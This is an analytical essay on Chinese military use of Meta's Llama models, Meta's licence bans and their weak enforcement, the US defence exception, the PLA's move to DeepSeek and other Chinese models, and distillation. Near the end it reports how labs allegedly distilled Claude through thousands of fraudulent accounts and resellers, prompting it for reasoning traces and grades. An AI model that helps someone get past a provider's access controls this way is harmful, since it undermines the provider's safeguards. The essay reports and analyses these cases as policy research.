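This comparison was rough, with ratings such as "usable" and "poor" rather than scores. It is still unusually helpful because it shows what one group could have used instead of Llama and how the group rated the two. On the tasks the group cared about, LLaMA gave no uplift over the ChatGLM models, which were about the same size, ran on the same two chips and wrote better Chinese.

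Cheung cites this paper as evidence that Chinese researchers saw a shortage of Chinese data as a problem to solve before Llama could be ready for military use, then describes how PLA experts overcame such problems. The Aiwu team overcame it by using another model, which weakens Cheung's claim that Llama had "emerged as a preferred model" for military and security applications. For the claim that Chinese researchers value Llama's flexibility, Cheung cites an article about the lessons of Llama 3.1 for China's AI content industry from the journal *China Outsourcing*, which is not a military source.

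### Patent applications that mention Llama

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, identifies five patent applications that PLA institutes filed between June and December 2024, proposing to use generative AI for intelligence work. Three refer to Llama, but such a reference can mean very little, since inventors often list every model that might work so that the patent covers as many versions as possible.

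A patent application from the AMS Systems Engineering Institute describes a method for summarising intelligence and refers to three Llama models, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and several Chinese models. It also refers to Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind described in papers but never released to the public. The inventors could not have run those three, so their list can't be a record of what they used.

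NUDT's patent application, for processing satellite images, is more likely to have involved real use of Llama. Its inventors refer repeatedly to two small models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on computer code. Models of that size would suit a team that wanted to run them on its own machines. But the inventors also put OpenAI's logo in their diagrams, and Haver could not establish whether they had used any of OpenAI's tools, so it is also uncertain whether they used Llama.

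The third application is interesting mainly because its first-listed inventor is Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT paper's two AMS authors. The inventors propose fine-tuning a general model to write short news briefs in Chinese from English-language websites, which is close to ChatBIT's purpose. They mention Llama and BLOOM among foreign models and ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan among Chinese ones. Six months after ChatBIT, Geng therefore regarded Llama as one of at least five options.

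Another of the five applications, from the AMS War Research Institute, describes using a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to turn public news into databases of political and economic events. The news is not secret, so the inventors had less to fear from sending it to an American company. Withholding Llama's weights would not have affected this project.

DataExa, a Xiamen company whose clients reportedly include several PLA commands, announced in October 2023 that the platform behind its Tianji military model included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A month later, its promotional video showed an intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. In September 2024 it applied for a patent on a method of fine-tuning military models that starts from Qwen. Haver judges that DataExa likely used both foreign and domestic models to develop Tianji. The evidence for the Chinese models is much more specific, though,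 and Llama may have been only an option the platform offered.

Haver warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work, and does not try to verify their technical claims. The warning applies most to DataExa's advertising, and less strongly to academics who need their project to look like a success and inventors who want to patent their method. From the evidence as a whole, Haver concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, but that the extent of PLA adoption and its effectiveness remain unclear.

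### Whether the PLA put any of it into service

None of these accounts identifies a PLA unit that uses a Llama model in its daily work. Pomfret and Pang note that the ChatBIT researchers did not specify whether their model had entered service, and that neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry answered questions. Cheung writes that the AMS experts considered ChatBIT ready for deployment. But the researchers, as quoted by Pomfret and Pang, describe strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore "in the future", after technical refinement.

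Armies don't usually publish papers on the software they rely on, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that the PLA had no Llama-based model in service. It may have had better Llama derivatives that nobody wrote about. The published work could equally be the best result of a few academic projects that ended once the researchers had published.

Purchasing records are a better place to look, because a military normally has to buy software it wants in many offices, or pay somebody to install it. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military procurement documents, most of them from late 2023 onwards, and identified three cases in which the buyer probably wanted it for intelligence work. One was a request for a tool to prepare training data that would work with an "OpenAI interface". Haver doesn't link any of the three to Llama, though the same kind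 of records did show the PLA rapidly adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

PLA researchers also had reasons to go slowly. In November 2023, researchers at Geng's own centre complained that they lacked specialised models and enough text to train them, partly because it is difficult to use state secrets for training. Three months later, colleagues there warned that ChatGPT-like systems were limited in ways that could have catastrophic consequences if the PLA built such systems into command and control. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopedias, saying they are limited to their training data and cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. ChatBIT's 100,000 records would also have gone out of date as events moved on.

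Cheung is right that there was substantial evidence of research, and the AVIC simulation in particular was more than idle curiosity. But the conclusion that the adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities" needs evidence that someone used them and did a job better as a result. A trial in which PLA analysts worked with and without ChatBIT could provide some of that evidence. To measure what Llama itself added, the researchers would also have to fine-tune ChatGLM, Qwen or Baichuan on the same 100,000 records and compare the result with ChatBIT.

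## What Meta's licence forbids and which militaries it allows

Meta banned military use in its licence for the first LLaMA and kept the ban in the terms of later versions. ChatBIT's makers therefore had no right to build a military model with Llama, and at first the Pentagon had none either. Meta made an exception for the United States in November 2024 and has since added American allies.

### The research licence of the first LLaMA

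Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* permits only non-commercial research. It forbids anyone to use, copy or modify the software for "military purposes", for surveillance or for biometric processing, such as face recognition. The bans also cover derivatives and any data the model produces, so an army that only used LLaMA's output to train another model would still breach the licence.

These terms covered ChatBIT's base model, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA. A university team with a science grant can fairly call its work non-commercial research, but answering questions for military analysts is a military purpose. The People's Armed Police engineers probably broke the same terms by testing the 7-billion-weight LLaMA for their command system, even though they chose ChatGLM in the end.

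If either team used a leaked copy, Meta's legal position is weaker. Under the agreement, people accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software, but a court might not hold someone to terms they had never seen. Meta could sue for copyright infringement instead, since it never gave those users permission to copy its work. But lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a computer produces them automatically. Meta's definition of "Software" doesn't help either, since it lists programs, algorithms and code but not weights.

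### The terms from Llama 2 onwards

With Llama 2, Meta moved its list of forbidden uses into a separate document, the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates. The policy bans uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and anything that falls under the State Department's arms-export rules. It names no country, so the military ban as written applied to both the US Army and the PLA.

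The ban comes under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, so it is arguable whether it covers an army that uses Llama only for payroll. Meta's interpretation of another ban in the policy suggests that the use matters more than the user. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electricity company may not use Llama to manage the grid, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to running critical infrastructure. By the same reasoning, army payroll might be acceptable. AVIC's radar-jamming simulation, which used Llama 2, would be hard to defend under any interpretation.

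Two other terms deal with competition. Fortune (2023) drew attention to the first when Llama 2 came out: any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a licence. A company that passes the limit later needs permission only for the next version. The clause did not keep Llama from China as such. Tencent, whose WeChat app had over a billion users, would have had to ask, but a start-up such as 01.AI would not, nor would an army, since it has no monthly users.

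The second term, in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, barred users from using the models or their outputs to improve any language model other than Llama and its derivatives. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, as long as the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". Meta gives the example of a developer who uses the 405-billion-weight model to write training data for a new model, and then calls the new model "Llama Xxxx". The name would not reliably show what the model was built from.

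| Release | Military use | Training other models on outputs | Companies with over 700 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Banned | Non-commercial research only | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Banned | Banned | Must ask Meta |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Banned | Allowed, with the "Llama" name | Must ask Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | No ban | Allowed | No special rule |

Meta gave up little practical control by allowing distillation, because it could hardly have enforced the old ban. The change mattered more to companies that were careful about licence terms, including Chinese ones below the user limit, which could now openly use Meta's largest model to generate training text.

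### Why Meta cannot enforce the ban against a foreign military

Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless someone sends them to Meta or publishes them.

Meta also doesn't know who has the weights. It asks for contact details before it lets anyone download Llama 2 from its Hugging Face page, but the licence allows recipients to pass the model on. On OpenI, a Chinese platform for sharing code and models, one repository contains the text of the Llama 2 licence, which refers to the use policy that bans military use. Anyone who copies a model from a third party's site can read the terms there without Meta learning their name.

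Developers can also easily relabel a derivative. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a Portuguese-language model built on Llama 2, keeps Meta's wording but replaces "Llama 2" with "Bode", so Bode's users also agree not to use the model for warfare or espionage. A less scrupulous team could have deleted the ban just as easily. An investigator with a copy of the weights could still trace them to Llama, but an army is unlikely to hand over a copy.

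If Meta did identify a PLA user and sue, the first LLaMA's licence would send the dispute to courts in San Mateo County, California. The PLA has no obvious property there for a court to seize, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to enforce an American judgment against China's own army. Meta would also struggle to show how much money it had lost on a model it gave away. Cancelling the licence would not help, because the downloaded weights would keep working.

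Meta could enforce its licence more easily against AVIC than against the PLA, since AVIC owns businesses in the United States, including the aircraft maker Cirrus. Meta would still have to prove what AVIC's researchers had run on computers in China.

US export rules do not fill this gap. They generally exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, as Meyer (2024) describes for encryption software. The Commerce Department expressly excluded published weights from its January 2025 controls on the most advanced closed models, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind those controls.

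That also limits the "trade compliance" clause in Meta's later licences, which requires users to obey applicable trade laws. The first LLaMA's licence was stricter because it barred anyone on a US restricted-parties list from downloading or using the model, whether or not the law did.

### Meta's reply to the reports on the PLA

Molly Montgomery, then Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters in November 2024 that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta introduced that policy with Llama 2, so it did not apply to ChatBIT, which was built on the original Llama. The original model's research licence also banned military use, however, so the PLA's use was still unauthorized.

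Meta supported its other argument, that the model was too outdated to matter, by pointing out that China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. National spending on that scale is weak evidence of how useful Llama was to six researchers with a grant. The argument also fits poorly with Meta's first one, because if Llama made no difference to a foreign military, Meta's ban on military use protected little.

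Meta announced no lawsuit against the researchers, and a lawsuit probably wouldn't have achieved much. The licence at least let Meta publicly disown their work. If the licence had allowed every use, Meta would have had to defend the PLA's use of Llama as permitted.

### Whom the licence does bind

Licences work much better on organisations with money, customers and lawyers. In July 2023 the American law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) was already advising clients on the licensing of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. LMSYS first published Vicuna only as a set of differences from LLaMA's weights, so people needed Meta's model to use it. Cloud companies that host Llama can also close customers' accounts and have reputations to protect, so Meta can put pressure on them in a way it can't on an unknown person with a copy of the weights.

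The industry letter in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Meta and Palantir signed, relies on this kind of mechanism. It calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on useful AI techniques. That approach is reasonable for a competitor within reach of US courts, but it offers very little against an army.

Any slowdown the ban caused in military use fell mostly on the US military, which Meta would rather have helped. For about twenty months from February 2023, American contractors that respected Meta's terms needed special permission for military work, while Chinese researchers who ignored the terms could proceed without it.

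### The American exception

Parts of the US government were using Llama before Meta changed its policy. Meta (2024) told NTIA in March 2024 that departments and agencies were building tools on Llama 2 to improve efficiency and services, which sounds like civilian work.

On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was also available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the companies that support them. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024) lists fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Booz Allen and Scale AI. Gizmodo described this as a shift away from Meta's use policy and tied it to the news about China from three days earlier. Meta may well have timed the announcement as a response, but it could not have arranged fourteen partnerships in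 three days.

Much of what Clegg described is office and maintenance work. Oracle was building a tool to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin used Llama for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes. IBM was bringing it to agencies' own data centres, where they could run it without sending anything to an outside company. Scale AI's project was closer to combat, as it was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg gave no user numbers or measured results for any of these projects.

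The Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy, from 2025, still bans military uses, warfare and espionage. Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the terms forbid what they want to do, and says it decides case by case. A contractor therefore needs Meta's consent to build a military product, and the public terms don't show which contractors have it.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells AI systems, announced Defense Llama, built on Llama 3, the same day. Scale said it had trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company offered it only inside controlled government systems. Much like ChatBIT, Defense Llama was a Llama model fine-tuned on military text, but it had a better base model and a ready customer.

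An advertisement on Scale's website showed a user asking which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting damage nearby, and the chatbot offering a list. The Intercept reported on the advertisement that November, and specialists in weapons and targeting told it that the advice was worthless or too generic to use. Scale replied that the advertisement was marketing and did not represent what the deployed model could do.

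That defence is plausible, since companies often write such examples themselves, and a bad advertisement is weak evidence about a product on a secret network. But the public has almost nothing else to judge the model by. Scale's announcement gave no test scores, so outsiders know less about Defense Llama's performance than about that of ChatBIT, whose makers at least published a comparison with Vicuna.

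There is some evidence that people used Defense Llama. At the launch, a Scale executive told the trade publication DefenseScoop that staff at some combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, could already reach the model on certain networks. This is stronger evidence of use than any known for ChatBIT, but it comes from the seller, and having access doesn't mean staff used the model regularly. Nobody has published evidence that Defense Llama changed a plan or saved its users time.

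### The extension to allies and the position in 2026

Meta's 2024 exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and European Union institutions. Their engineers could have downloaded the weights long before, but Meta's legal permission matters to a defence ministry that has to satisfy its own lawyers.

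European contractors face a second obstacle because Meta's use policies for the versions of Llama that handle images as well as text, including Llama 4, grant no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. A French firm could buy a product that an American company had built on Llama 4, but it would need separate consent from Meta to build one itself.

The Pentagon has turned mainly to companies that sell closed models. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta, to develop AI tools for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Its internal AI portal, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, and it is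 approved only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Intercept had to sue to obtain the Pentagon contract records it reported on, which concern the same four companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

The Pentagon may still be using Llama, because contractors can put it inside other products, where it would not show up in a list of chatbots. But the military's most visible general-purpose tools do not depend on Meta's weights.

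Meta has since used different licences for different models. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence of its small open model as Apache 2.0, which doesn't ban military use, so the licence lets the PLA use Muse Glimmer as freely as the US Army. The much larger Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, and in announcing the model Meta mentioned only "limited commercial terms".

Meta now relies on withholding the weights of its best models. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in October 2026 that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capability. Keeping a model closed lets Meta refuse a customer and enforce that refusal, which a licence could never do.

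### Who gains more from the same weights

Wang also said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Clegg had argued in 2024 that the American economy and American security would both benefit if American models became the world standard, as Linux and Android did for other software. Just Security argues that openly released software already underpins American dominance in technology, and that a policy of denying rivals every benefit would end in withholding American AI from the whole world.

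These are mainly arguments about markets and influence. People sometimes draw a narrower military conclusion from them, that use by the United States and its allies offsets use by the PLA. For that to be true, the allies' uplift has to be worth more than the PLA's, with each measured against its own best alternative. Access to the same file does not mean equal gains, as these invented figures for 2024 show:

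| Task on a closed network | US team: best alternative, then Llama | PLA team: ChatGLM, then Llama | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft orders in its own language | 5 months, 3 months | 3 months, 4 months | US, by 2 months |
| Search English technical reports | 5 months, 3 months | 6 months, 3 months | PLA, by 1 month |

In the first row, the PLA team would use ChatGLM, as the People's Armed Police engineers did, so it gains nothing from Llama. In the second, the team is the bigger beneficiary because Llama's English is better. Months are also a crude measure, because two months saved on maintenance manuals might matter less in a war than one month saved on radar jamming, or much more if the manuals keep aircraft flying.

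American agencies had strong alternatives to Llama. Three days after Clegg's announcement, Anthropic and Palantir said they would offer the closed Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon could realistically use a closed American model instead of Llama, but a PLA team with secrets to keep hardly could. That is a reason to think Llama was more useful to the PLA, although good Chinese open models reduced the PLA's need for it. The published evidence doesn't show which effect was larger, because no one has tested either side's tools with and without Llama.

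The comparison also leaves out the option of giving the weights privately to Scale AI, Lockheed Martin and allied ministries instead of publishing them. The allies would have kept most of their gain without the PLA getting the weights. Anyone justifying a public release on military grounds therefore has to show that publication itself helps the allies, for instance because thousands of outside developers find faults and write tools. Clegg does credit such contributors with faster innovation and lower costs. One could also argue that a privately shared model would soon have leaked, as the first LLaMA did within about a week, though defence contractors have far more practice at keeping files secret than a loose group of academic applicants.

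The offset argument is stronger for Muse Spark Open in 2026 than it was for the early Llamas. A PLA team can choose Chinese open models that Lambert ranks above Muse Spark Open, so Meta's release probably adds little to what China's military can do. American agencies would be reluctant to build on those Chinese models, so they have fewer open weights to run on their own machines. Two other American companies, OpenAI and Nvidia, also publish weights, so the gain to the Pentagon may be modest as well.

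## What the Chinese military used after Llama

Chinese military projects after 2024 show roughly whether other models could replace Llama. If organisations that had used Llama later did similar work with other models, they could have managed without Llama by the time they switched. Most of the later models in the public record are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Chinese developers and military researchers also collected text from closed American models, which Meta could not have prevented by withholding Llama.

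### A military intelligence model built on ChatGLM

In October 2024 a research academy belonging to the arms maker NORINCO applied for a patent on a language model for military intelligence. Its inventors started from ChatGLM, the model family that the People's Armed Police engineers had preferred to Llama.

The inventors want to train the model on far more sensitive material than ChatBIT's online records. According to Haver, the material includes reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data on weapons, as well as public sources. The inventors sort it into nine datasets and have military specialists check the examples used for fine-tuning. They also keep a separate store of recent intelligence, which the system draws on when it prepares questions for the model. This store partly addresses *PLA Daily*'s complaint that large models are limited to their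 training data.

The inventors claim that the model could help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging how useful the intelligence was. China's patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but inventors don't have to show that a system works well to get a patent. Haver reports no test results.

The choice of base model is more informative than the claims. Training on agents' reports requires weights that run on a closed network, which ChatGLM provided. Only two months earlier, other NORINCO researchers were exploring Llama 2 70B for their simulated forces.

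A contractor may have moved to Chinese weights even sooner. TRS, a data company that sells intelligence software, says it adopted a DeepSeek model as the base for its own in April 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3. It names NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers for the model's intelligence version. But TRS published this account in April 2025, when an early connection with DeepSeek helped its marketing.

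### DeepSeek in the procurement notices

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Haver found the first PLA or defence-industry purchasing document that named the company in February. By late May there were more than 150 references to DeepSeek, though some came from the same documents. References to ChatGLM and Qwen were much less common.

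In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) report finding dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools on the PLA's purchasing site over six months. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even 50 notices would be one in 90,000. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that the number is small. Private companies won most of the contracts.

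Reuters separately reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records, and BusinessWorld published the findings in October 2025. Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek and one referring to Qwen. They could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study or establish whether suppliers had built all the products.

Some of the claims in those records are hard to interpret. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, which suggests that an ordinary simulation handled most of the assessment and the language model had a smaller part. According to the Reuters review, NORINCO's P60, a vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, also runs on DeepSeek,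 but Reuters doesn't explain what a language model does in it.

The better evidence for substitution is that DeepSeek and ChatGLM turn up in organisations that had previously worked with Llama:

| Organisation | Work with Llama | Work with Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| NORINCO | Explored Llama 2 70B for simulated forces, August 2024 | ChatGLM patent, October 2024; P60 vehicle with DeepSeek, February 2025 |
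| AVIC | Llama 2 in a radar-jamming simulation, October 2024 | A team at its Shenyang aircraft institute was using DeepSeek by May 2025 |
| NUDT | Named Llama 2 7B in a patent application, October 2024 | Published papers recommending DeepSeek for command and electronic warfare, 2025 |

AVIC's Chengdu design institute comes closest to being an example of a switch away from Llama. It was probably behind the jamming simulation, and its experts have since written in favour of DeepSeek. But these organisations are very large, and nobody has shown that a particular team dropped Llama and repeated its project with another model.

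None of these accounts describes a tender that specified Llama. This is weak evidence that the PLA had stopped using it, because an officer would have good reason not to request an American model in a public notice. A supplier could also fill a request for "DeepSeek" with a Llama-based model, since DeepSeek used Llama to build two of the smaller models it released with R1.

### Why PLA authors favoured DeepSeek

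PLA authors praise DeepSeek for being under Chinese control, running on Chinese chips and having a low cost. The argument about control is weaker than it sounds, because an army that had downloaded Llama's weights already controlled that version and Meta could not switch it off. With a Chinese model, the army can also hope for continued new versions and help from the developer. The preference is also partly political. Cheung and Lau describe Chinese sources celebrating DeepSeek as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty".

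According to PLA researchers, DeepSeek needs so little computing power that its reasoning can run on Huawei processors less advanced than the best foreign ones. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its machines mainly around Huawei chips.

However, military researchers were slower to give up American chips than American weights. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at NUDT and seven other defence-linked universities referred to Nvidia's A100. Only 15 cited Huawei's Ascend chips for AI work. The United States had banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, and Reuters could not tell whether the researchers' chips had arrived before then.

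An NUDT paper credits DeepSeek's design with using about 40 per cent less energy in training than models in GPT-4's class, and gives this as a reason to run it near the battlefield. The saving doesn't support that conclusion, because a unit that downloads the finished weights doesn't train the model and uses energy only to run it.

According to another paper, DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so that ratio is a guess. The full V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A small drone would need one of the much smaller and less capable versions.

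PLA authors also have doubts. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They recommend V3 as more compact, although the full models are the same size. They warn, however, that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complain of varying delays, results they can't reproduce when the network is under strain, and tests too small to prove much. Most of these problems would affect a Llama model too, so they are reasons to delay using language models in weapons rather than to return to Llama.

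### The House committees' report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation. As the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) makes clear, they were mainly concerned with American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, almost the reverse of the worry about Llama in 2024. But their staff also examined Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, describes five of the notices:

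| Notice | Models | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to run and adapt on an office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for developing a command system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and AI agents, on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
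| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a practice network |

These are requests, and the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The requests do show that buyers could name several alternatives. In May 2026, models from four companies were named for one project, so losing any one supplier would hardly have stopped it. The October 2024 notice predates V3 and R1, which shows that the PLA was already interested in Chinese weights before DeepSeek became famous.

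Chinese models had also become dangerous enough that Llama's age mattered. In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee describe a test that an American AI company reported in September 2026. In that test, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks without human help, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier because of its hacking ability. A PLA cyber unit with access to Zhipu's weights would have little use for a Llama model from 2024.

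A Chinese developer may also help its military customers directly. According to the committees, people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but their report doesn't describe the conversations.

### What the change of models proves

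By 2025 the PLA could replace Llama in most of the work that its public records describe. Chinese open weights met the same need for privacy, handled Chinese better and, in DeepSeek's case, were among the strongest open models. Buyers who preferred domestic products therefore didn't have to accept a worse model.

Choices made in 2025 are much weaker evidence about 2023. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did not exist when the first LLaMA leaked, and ChatGLM-6B appeared two weeks after the leak. Depending on when they started, ChatBIT's makers may have had much weaker alternatives to Llama than buyers had in 2025.

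The switch also does not show that DeepSeek or Qwen was developed independently of Llama. The military teams may still have benefited from their work with Llama, since a team that had learned to clean military records and test the results on Llama 2 could reuse those skills with DeepSeek.

The House committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They mean mainly closed models, whose weights no Chinese company had.

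### How distillation works

The model that supplies the outputs in distillation is usually called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability *p* to every token in its vocabulary, and the student gives its own probability *q*. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*loss = −Σ p × ln q,*

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

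Suppose the teacher is continuing "The ship left port at" and gives "dawn" a probability of 60 per cent, "noon" 30 and "midnight" 10. Someone who has the teacher's weights can read all three numbers. An API customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, perhaps "dawn", so the student trains as if "dawn" had a probability of 1, and the loss is −ln *q* for that word. Asking the same question 100 times and counting the answers would give the 60 per cent only to within about five percentage points.

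Developers can do a lot with text alone. A long answer contains thousands of tokens, and a good one also shows how to break a problem into steps. Training on such answers is the same as ordinary instruction fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples.

Even a few million answers are far too little text to train a base model from random weights, so Vicuna's developers needed LLaMA as well as ChatGPT.

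### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the most detailed account of distillation by Chinese companies, accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

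DeepSeek's staff gave Claude completed answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produced examples for training a reasoning model. They also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers can use such grades to train another model by reinforcement learning, adjusting its weights so that its own answers score higher. This works even if the model is not trained on any text Claude wrote.

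The fees are small. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $390,000 and DeepSeek's 150,000 about $4,500. These estimates are rough and exclude the price of the prompts, but a university group could afford the smaller amount.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It linked some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But it hasn't published this evidence, so outsiders can't check it against the Chinese denials. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and it uses the account to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

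American officials have since made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo of 23 April 2026 that mostly Chinese actors were using disguised accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Kratsios accepted that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities but said they sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

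In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies claim that DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1, and that Alibaba used it to improve Qwen. If so, the Chinese models the PLA favours were trained partly on the outputs of closed American models.

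It is less certain how much distillation contributed to the companies' rapid progress. The agencies call it the "core" of the companies' strategy, while CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, calls it "part of the reason" for their progress. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, though it may have taken more from OpenAI. Microsoft researchers reportedly saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

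A small amount of fine-tuning text can change a model's behaviour out of proportion to its length, as with ChatBIT's 100,000 records, so the amount of text the six companies extracted is a poor guide to its effect. The agencies estimate that amount at billions of tokens, compared with the trillions in a modern pre-training run. A fair test would be to train the same base model with and without the American outputs and compare the results.

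### Military researchers and closed models

Military groups have also used closed models. In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which included cases involving GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Both are old, inexpensive models, and by mid-2024 the largest Llama 3.1 model was more capable than either. In other cases, a group had shrunk a model of its own.

Developers also use distillation to shrink their own models, training a smaller model from the large one so that it runs faster or fits on a cheaper machine. Distilling a Chinese or in-house model takes nothing from an American company, so a count of military papers that mention distillation would overstate how much the PLA takes from closed American models.

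The AMS Systems Engineering Institute's patent application on summarising intelligence has the word "distillation" in its title, and its inventors propose to combine large models with lightweight ones. They list both American and Chinese large models, so it is hard to tell whether the teacher (the large model whose outputs train the smaller one) would be an American service or a Chinese model on the institute's own server.

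The AMS War Research Institute's proposal to label news events with GPT-3.5 Turbo is similarly ambiguous. Haver says its inventors discuss using OpenAI's interface to fine-tune the model. They may have planned to customise GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, in which case OpenAI would have kept the resulting weights and could have closed the account. Or they may have wanted its labels to train another model, which they could keep.

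Haver also infers from a shipbuilding institute's request for a tool with an "OpenAI interface" that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology. But the institute may only have wanted compatible software, since many developers, including DeepSeek, let their models accept requests in OpenAI's format.

### Weights and outputs compared

For a military laboratory, downloading weights and distilling a closed model have different costs and risks:

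| | Llama weights | Chinese open weights | Outputs of a closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory gets | A complete model | A complete model, usually better in Chinese | Examples and grades, but no model |
| What it pays for | Adapting and running the model | The same | Access, a base model and further training |
| What the developer can see | Nothing after the download | Nothing, unless the laboratory asks for help | Every request, though a reseller can hide who sent it |
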